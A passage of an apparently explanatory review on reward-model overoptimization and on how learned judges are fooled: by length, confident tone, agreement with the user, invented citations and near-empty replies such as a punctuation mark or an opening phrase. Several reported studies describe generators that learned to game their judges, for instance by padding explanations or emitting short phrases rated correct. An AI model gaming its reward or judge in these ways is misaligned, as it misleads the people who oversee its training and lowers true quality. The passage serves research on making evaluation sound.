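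This theory explains why gains level off, but it doesn't imply that they reverse. If a judge scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, the average quality of the chosen answers equals their average score, so optimizing harder can't lower average quality. Quality declines only if the judge misestimates expected quality from its data, as trained reward models do.

To test the role of M, the number of training comparisons, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and 57% for a straight line in M.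 The square root fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

The model fits better than its assumptions would suggest. Its independence assumption rules out learning from one answer about similar ones, as real reward models do, and the gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined were not normally distributed. The researchers leave human preferences and trained generators to future work, so the results so far apply to selecting or reweighting answers.

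### Overoptimization without a reward model

Overoptimization also occurs when developers skip the reward model and train the generator directly on preference pairs. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), implicitly scores each answer by how much more probable training has made it than it was under the original generator, so the generator in effect serves as its own reward model.

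Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 was the gold judge and decided whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. As the researchers loosened the constraint that kept a model close to its original version, its win rate rose and then fell. With a loose constraint, models often performed best after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods.

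The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve, so this is weak evidence for the curve's logarithmic term.

The generator has no separate judge to exploit here, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate theirs with three possible answers and a dataset in which one person prefers the first answer to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The generator satisfies DPO's training objective if it writes each of these two answers half the time. It satisfies the objective equally well if it almost never writes either and instead writes the third, which nobody has evaluated. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability to answers outside the data.

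### What a limit on KL divergence protects

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like early stopping. At a given divergence from its starting point, a generator got the same gold score whatever the penalty's strength, including with no penalty. The penalized generator got a higher proxy score, though, so it would have looked better to the developer than an unpenalized one of the same quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

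If a KL penalty only decides where training stops, a strong penalty can stop it too early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related point that a KL penalty also limits how much the generator can learn. In the creative-writing study, Raychev and colleagues weakened DPO's constraint by a factor of 50, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is based on wins in paired comparisons. The recorded divergence at these peaks was below 1 nat, so the generators may still have been on the rising part of the curve, where further optimization improves true quality.

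Kwa and colleagues prove that stopping at a fixed divergence gives no protection if the judge's errors have a heavy tail. Their proof raises the total probability of answers scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is any fixed number. These answers add at least about c to the average score. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how many times more common they have become. With a heavy tail, the original probability of scoring above t falls more slowly than exponentially, so this logarithm grows more slowly than t and the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. True quality hardly changes when the extreme scores come from the judge's errors, because the generator behaves as before on all but a fraction c/t of its answers.

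Training may not produce such a generator, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably would not under an ordinary penalty. They also point out that a judge whose scores have an upper limit cannot be exploited this way.

The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed, so heavy tails may not explain why the gold scores of 2022 fell. They suspect instead that errors and quality were related, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails. In their example, the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but affect only answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Nearly all the very highest scores then go to these answers, so even extreme selection cannot raise average quality by more than one standard deviation.

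KL divergence is also hard to compare across experiments. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, although the two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. A generator can change in ways that affect neither score, and a small, well-aimed shift can change its behavior greatly.

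*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the logged KL divergence rose from about 0.001 to 0.007 nats. If those KL values described whole answers, they could account for a drop of at most about 8 points in the accuracy of sampled answers. They are more likely averages per token, which add up over a long answer, and some of the measured drop may be noise because the test was small. Over the full training run, accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 points, so a developer who took the small KL values as reassurance would have been badly misled.

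### Whether a gold judge can stand in for the truth

A gold judge is a trained model, so a falling gold score shows directly only that the two models' scores have diverged. If the gold judge and the proxy share an error, optimization can exploit it and raise both scores, in which case the curve understates the loss of true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the mismatch between the gold judge and what people want.

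For example, in the sponge riddle, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold judge scored this answer 0.55 and the correct answer 0.48.

Raychev and colleagues' gold judge learned from readers' votes on human-written stories and agreed with 79% of the votes in a held-out set. That agreement is weak evidence of its reliability on stories that a generator has optimized. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating opened with the same line. A generator may also deceive the gold judge outright. The researchers checked the gold judge against a different, larger model, which compared outputs from generators trained with the two kinds of judge. In 42 of 80 cases, close to chance, the larger model preferred the output that the gold judge had favored.

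Experiments in which the correct answer is known avoid this problem. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The generator had to explain which features caused each decision. Each program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered.

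One judge in the study checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones. Over 150 training steps, its score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The generator had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. When the generator was trained on the exact score instead, that score reached 0.87. In ten further runs with different models and settings, training on the flawed judge always gave a lower true score than training on the exact score, though the gap varied. The decline in true quality is therefore not just an artifact of using a gold judge.

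A decline in true quality is also not inevitable. In the same study, a judge that could not tell certain related features apart did no clear harm, and the true score rose to between 0.81 and 0.84. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that accuracy fell at large n on some datasets and rose steadily on others.

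More selection also improved robots' average performance while harming it on one task. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used imperfect judges to choose among n possible actions for a robot. Across 60 cases, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect judge. But when the task was handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75.

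## What makes a wrong answer convincing

Optimization can exploit a judge only if some feature of an answer wins the judge's approval without making the answer correct. Researchers look for such features by changing how an answer is presented without changing the answer itself, or by comparing people's verdicts with the results of a careful check. One of the most thorough studies concerns the explanations that usually accompany answers.

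### Explaining the wrong answer

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges were language models that accept images, from a small open model with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without seeing a correct answer, they rated each proposed answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong.

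The judges saw each answer alone and then with various explanations. A plain explanation justified the answer in ordinary language, for instance by identifying which line on a chart ends second from the bottom. Another kind was the reasoning that the generator wrote while answering, and a third was that reasoning rewritten using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats. The two controls were an empty explanation, which contained vague references to "key visual elements", and an explanation taken from a different question.

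| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in criterion | Change in discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Generator's reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Borrowed | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

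Each of the three plausible explanations cut the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 points. Even when a judge had labeled a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for an empty explanation.

Deliberate persuasion did no better than a plain justification. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect. The rewriting instructions kept the original evidence, so rhetoric seems to add little once an answer has a coherent argument. Attackers have found content-free phrases that raise judges' scores, but empty text in the style of an ordinary explanation did not help here.

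Accurate evidence can also support a wrong answer. In a further test with photographs, 12 of the judges rejected 57.5% of wrong answers that came with a plain explanation. When the researchers drew a red box around the object the answer named, the figure fell to 50.3%. The box marked that object correctly, just as the Belphin argument quoted a real line from the story.

Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasion. They answered 93% of 70 easy questions correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%.

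The effect varied widely between judges. Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points among the open models and by 4 to 13 points in four of the six proprietary ones, but rose in the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Every judge ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which may exaggerate the problem. However, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason first.

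### Becoming lenient or losing the ability to tell

The explanations also made judges reject fewer correct answers. A judge that accepts more answers, right and wrong, has become more lenient, which signal detection theory distinguishes from becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, a number that varies normally with a standard deviation of 1. The average impression is D higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The judge rejects an answer if the impression falls below a threshold t, measured from the average for wrong answers. Let z convert a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then z(wrong answers rejected) is t and z(correct answers rejected) is t − D, which gives

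discriminability = D = z(wrong rejected) − z(correct rejected)

criterion = t − D/2 = ½ × [z(wrong rejected) + z(correct rejected)].

The criterion is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages, and a negative value means the judge leans toward acceptance. For the average rates without explanations, discriminability is 0.54 and the criterion is −0.46, so the judges were already lenient. With plain explanations, discriminability is 0.61 and the criterion is −0.84.

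Cai and colleagues did this calculation for each judge and averaged the changes, as the table shows. Plausible explanations clearly shifted the criterion toward acceptance, while the change in discriminability was too small to distinguish from zero. The theory cannot distinguish between a lower threshold and every answer looking more plausible, because both produce the same rates.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges' gains on correct answers nearly offset their extra mistakes on wrong ones. The shift is clearer in the judge–truth gap, which widened from 20 points to 32 under plain explanations. The average acceptance rate rose from 67% to 78%, while 47% of the answers were correct.

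A uniform increase in leniency would not change which answer best-of-n picks, since adding the same bonus to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does matter when a judge accepts or rejects answers one at a time. Optimization can add a second problem by favoring whichever explanations work best on the judge. Nobody selected the explanations in this experiment for their success, so a judge may show the 13-point drop even without optimization.

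Explanations also make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult two-option questions along with a language model's answer. Adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%, and with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The formulas above, applied to these averages, give a criterion shift of about 0.25 toward acceptance, somewhat less than the judges' shift.

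Some participants did notice contradictions. One wrong explanation had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but listed Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations were inconsistent, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

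### Length

Researchers noticed length bias early because preference training made answers visibly longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models against reward models on three tasks. On one task, answering questions from the WebGPT dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Improvement at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on a dialogue task and 53% on technical questions. Most of the rest came from writing longer answers.

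They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting generator beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the generator trained with the reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored length. Such a bias can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original generator produced longer text and won only 48%.

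Length bias persists in some judges and has reversed in others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models compare a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one. The correct solution was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The oldest model favored padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, penalized padding and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

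People also like longer answers, until the text becomes repetitive (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023). In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language-model judges, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers exceeded people's by 11.3 points, while two small models favored length slightly less than people did.

Longer answers often contain more information, so preferring them can be a reasonable shortcut. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) varied how often the more informative answer in a pair was misleading. Judges were more than 65% accurate when it was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only just above chance when it was misleading in 50%. A generator that learns to write informative wrong answers would also raise this share.

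### Confident tone and technical language

Hosking and colleagues told language models to answer in different styles and asked crowdworkers, who could use Wikipedia or Google where necessary, to mark factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Style | Answers in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found factual errors |
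|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Assertive answers contained the most errors of the first three styles, yet crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The contrast is large, although the researchers' figures come from only a few dozen answers per style and the instructions affected length as well as tone, with cautious answers tending to be shorter. Technical language made little difference. Crowdworkers found about a quarter as many faulty answers as the researchers did when the language was technical, compared with a fifth when it was simple.

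Reward models, too, score confident answers higher. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of otherwise unchanged answers. Hedging the correct answer this way lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Wrong answers also scored higher when stated directly than when hedged, so a generator trained against these models would lose reward for expressing doubt even when the doubt was justified.

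Some recent language-model judges are much harder to mislead with tone. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired confident wrong answers with hesitant correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99% of the time, and two open models about 93%. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a well-known set about common misconceptions, so the judges may have already known many of the answers.

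### Agreement with the reader

A wrong answer can also be convincing because it agrees with a mistaken belief the reader already holds. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 points. People also favored truthful answers.

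Later work narrows the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. The datasets record people's choices, but agreement was not randomly varied, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments on explanations.

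The experimental evidence is clearer for reward models. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models favored the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model did worst, but one recent model still favored the suggestion 58% of the time.

### Citations and formatting

Invented citations misled the judges in Yin and colleagues' study far more than confidence did. The researchers added fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the correct ones plain. As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 26B 51%, about chance. The results include no comparison with wrong answers that lacked these additions, so the judges might have made some of these errors anyway. But warning them about false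 authority raised accuracy to 91%, 83% and 75%, which suggests that the additions caused many of the errors.

A label alone can have a similar effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that judges favored answers labeled as written by an expert over those labeled as written by an ordinary human, and favored both over answers of unknown origin.

Real sources helped people judge answers more accurately. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to answers that had no explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Most of the linked pages were accurate and relevant, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to invented sources.

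Formatting had a smaller effect on models. When Yin and colleagues added headings and typeset equations to wrong mathematical solutions and left correct ones as plain text, the three model judges still picked the correct solution 91–98% of the time. The test did not include human judges.

### What style controls remove

Developers can estimate how strongly a judge's score depends on a surface feature and subtract that part:

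adjusted score = score − g × feature,

where g is the estimated increase in score per unit of the feature. Fein and colleagues did something similar inside the reward model. They averaged its internal activations for padded and for concise correct solutions, took the difference between the averages as the direction for length, and removed that component before the model computed a score.

The method worked for length. In a test that selected the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007. But accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had not been the main source of error. The method also reduced the penalty on hedging. It failed for agreement, because weakening a reward model's support for wrong suggestions also weakened its support for correct ones or had other drawbacks.

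Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model with a length penalty. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty. The researchers conclude that optimization had moved from one flawed feature to another, but the penalty may have discouraged hedging directly, since hedges add words.

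A test on a fixed set of answers would not have exposed the problem, because length can stop affecting the scores of those answers while the generator learns to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out.

### A clean solution with one wrong sum

Subtracting the effect of style from a judge's scores doesn't help when the wrong answer looks the same as the correct one. Suppose two solutions are identical except that one gives 17 × 24 as 408 and the other gives it as 398. They have the same length, tone and layout, so a style control changes both scores equally. A judge that missed the error before will still miss it unless it does the multiplication.

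*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of weakness. GPT-4o wrote mathematical solutions with errors of calculation, logic or notation, and language models scored them for correctness from 0 to 5. On problems from one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the faulty solutions an average of 3.48, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them 4.20. The researchers then added persuasive sentences. The most effective kind appealed to the judge's supposed past assessments and raised scores by an average of 3.55% where it worked. The original scores may partly reflect fair credit for correct steps, but the judges' leniency toward the errors was probably a larger problem than the effect of the persuasive sentences.

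The explanations in the 14-judge study also influenced judges through their content. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made judges more likely to accept an answer and borrowed ones made them much less likely to, although both were similar in fluency, reading level and variety of vocabulary. Controlling for those surface features could not have distinguished the two kinds. The judges responded to whether the explanation supported the answer, as a good judge should, but they often failed to check whether the image supported the explanation.

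## Adversarial examples for learned judges

Some judges accept not only plausible solutions with an arithmetic error but also outputs that contain no answer, such as a single punctuation mark. These outputs are adversarial examples, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines as specially crafted inputs that lead machine-learning models to make incorrect predictions. The best-known ones are photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice, which cause an image classifier to name the wrong object. Optimizing a generator against a judge can produce adversarial examples without anyone designing them, because the process searches for outputs that the judge accepts.

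### Verdicts without data

A judge that accepts or rejects answers is a classifier. It gives a verdict on every possible input, but its training examples cover very few of them. Training makes the verdicts on those examples mostly right. On other inputs, the verdict depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate, and training has not directly corrected it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that a common type of neural network is almost always confident in these places. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Someone who moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a region that the line never leaves. At distance x along that line, the score for "accept"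 exceeds the score for "reject" by

lead = a + b × x,

where a and b are fixed numbers, and the network's confidence in "accept" is 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)). Unless b is exactly zero, confidence in one of the two verdicts approaches 100% as x grows. If a is 0 and b is 0.1, confidence in "accept" is 73% at a distance of 10 and over 99.99% at a distance of 100, even if the training data contain nothing in that direction.

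This argument applies only if inputs can be arbitrarily far from the data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when the inputs have a limited range. Language models read tokens from a fixed list and have a different architecture, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But it shows that a model can be highly confident about an input unlike any it has seen.

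Adversarial examples can also come from patterns in the data. A classifier may learn features that predict the right label but that people would not notice or rely on, and changing those features changes the verdict. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2019 proposal that adversarial vulnerability is therefore a property of the dataset and not necessarily of the training method.

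Learned judges are exposed to both problems. A reward model learns from pairs of answers that are nearly all genuine attempts, so it gets little training in how to score a blank answer. A language model is trained on far more text, but that text probably includes few examples of someone grading a blank answer.

### Empty answers and fluent ones

Spot-checking exposes content-free outputs much more reliably than fluent errors. Any reader would reject a punctuation mark as the solution to a mathematics problem, but might well miss a hidden error in a fluent solution.

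A judge can handle some kinds of faulty answer much better than others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a judge trained to score answers to questions about images, using 250 faulty answers of each of four kinds. The judge gave undeserved credit in 1.5% of cases when the answer was irrelevant, 5.6% when it was wrong but plausible, 11.5% when it stopped before a final answer, and 18.0% when it came from a targeted search for the judge's weaknesses. The judge was 95.0% accurate on ordinary answers.

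This judge included a conventional program that checked extracted values. Without it, accuracy on ordinary answers was 95.3%, but undeserved credit for the targeted answers rose to 21.2%. A developer who compared the two versions only on ordinary answers would have seen no reason to keep the program.

### How often judges accept an empty answer

An early demonstration used chat benchmarks in which GPT-4 compared a model's replies with those of a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gave the same reply to every request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 requests, it won 86.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The null model also scored 83.0 on a second benchmark and 9.55 out of 10 on a third.

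Constant replies that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. The successful reply made the judge misidentify which parts of its input were the answers to compare. Zheng and colleagues refined it on a separate set of requests, so it did not depend on the benchmark's questions. But they designed it to fool the judge, and an ordinary generator would be very unlikely to write such a reply by chance.

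Much simpler adversarial inputs arose in an ordinary training run. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that their generator had stopped answering questions and mostly wrote only a short phrase announcing a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, rated about 90% of these replies correct, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges, all of which also had the correct answers, on ten near-empty replies. These were a blank space, punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages. The questions came from five datasets, three of them mathematical. The last column of the table gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test with ordinary answers.

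| Judge | Near-empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty replies. A judge's results on one subject also did not predict its results on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on a mixed-subject dataset and 28.2% on competition mathematics, while o1 accepted 0.4% on competition mathematics and 17.6% on school arithmetic.

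Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest acceptance rate but was almost useless as a judge. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

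Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges accept a blank response, even when given the correct answer, because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. In support of this, leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder mathematics set. But on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so judges solving the question themselves can't be the whole explanation.

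The effect of the prompt may also resolve an apparent conflict with *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested judges on 13 classes of input, including isolated symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. Qwen2.5 72B accepted no more than 1.3% of inputs in any of the six classes the paper highlights, but its prompt left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. An acceptance rate therefore depends on the judge's instructions as well as the underlying model.

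The best judges in that study were trained to output a verdict directly. The larger of two such models, with 3 billion parameters, accepted at most 1.1% in the highlighted classes, while one mathematical model that reasoned first accepted 77.9% in its worst class. Huang, Zeng and colleagues argue that a misleading input can steer the reasoning that precedes a verdict. But training to tell right answers from wrong ones probably matters more than the output format, because most of the judges in the table above also gave verdicts without written reasoning, and some of them accepted nearly everything.

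### Fourteen classes and seven judges

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report the most systematic audit so far in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They added opening phrases to the same 13 classes as a fourteenth, then gave seven open judges one typical input from each class as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. The judges again had the correct answers. The table shows results for two of the classes, and its last row is an eighth model they also audited.

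| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts an isolated symbol | Accepts an opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.7% | 69% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 97.9% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6 35B (2026) | not measured | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (2026) | not measured | 0% | 1.5% |

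The first two judges are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but one accepted almost none of the 14 inputs and the other accepted an opening phrase on most problems. Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model more accurate on ordinary answers but much worse at rejecting empty ones.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. Qwen3.6 35B accepted essentially one class of input, but on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8 27B accepted no class on more than 1.5% of problems. Neither result rules out weaknesses outside the 14 classes, or even within them. Lyu and colleagues report that the acceptance rate for a single input can differ from the average for its class by up to 67 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B accepted the isolated symbols in the earlier study 8.3% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the one symbol in this audit.

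### Why one input fools many judges

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools models other than the one it was made for. Researchers observed transfer in image classifiers soon after they discovered adversarial examples. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that two different models share a significant fraction of the directions in which a change to the input fools them. They also constructed cases where adversarial examples do not transfer.

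One explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models is that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) adds that transfer would be impossible if models learned distinct, robust features. In image classification, inputs that cause any error transfer easily, but inputs designed to produce a particular wrong label rarely do. A judge that can only accept or reject an answer can misjudge a wrong one only by accepting it, so this obstacle to transfer doesn't apply.

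Near-empty replies clearly transfer between judges. A generator trained against Qwen2.5 72B learned opening phrases that also worked on Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and translations of one phrase worked too. Different companies trained these judges on much the same public text, including many worked solutions that begin with such phrases. This shared data is a plausible cause of the transfer, but none of these experiments varied the training data to test it.

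Judges also make the same mistakes on ordinary answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

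effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

The effective number of independent votes is 1.4 for these three judges and 2.2 for the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where ρ was 0.39. All nine judges in that panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may explain the shared errors, but they do not identify the cause. Adjusting for how difficult the items were for weaker models made almost no difference on this benchmark. Wrong labels in the benchmark could also contribute, since accurate judges would all disagree with them. Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open models (average correlation 0.07).

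Transfer between judges also has limits. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten open reward models ranked one-token answers to the same question. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. The fine-tuned DeepSeek judge and its original version share nearly all their training, yet one accepted an isolated symbol almost five times as often as the other. Neither comparison tests whether fluent errors transfer between judges, which requires optimizing answers against one judge and scoring them with another.

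### Whether the generator ever writes it

Training can reinforce an output only if the generator produces it. If a generator writes N answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded answers of a given kind is

N × (share of answers of that kind) × (share of those that the judge accepts).

Lyu and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters as the generator. Before any special preparation, it wrote an answer from one of the 14 classes only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. At 256 answers per step, even a judge that accepted every such answer would reward one only about once every 36 steps. In one 300-step training run against a vulnerable judge, the generator produced five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never began to exploit the judge.

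These frequencies come from one small generator and a list of known weaknesses. In the failed run that Zhao and colleagues describe, a generator with 7 billion parameters found an opening phrase that its judge accepted. But Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a generator of similar size partly against the original DeepSeek judge and saw no exploitation, even though that judge had accepted more than 20% of the inputs in four of their six highlighted classes. They suspect that the generator was too weak to exploit it.

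In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and concluded that whether a generator can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. An audit with a fixed list of inputs can therefore overstate the danger by including outputs the generator never writes. They warn that it may also understate the danger, because the generator's outputs change during training while the list stays the same.

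## How reinforcement learning finds a judge's errors

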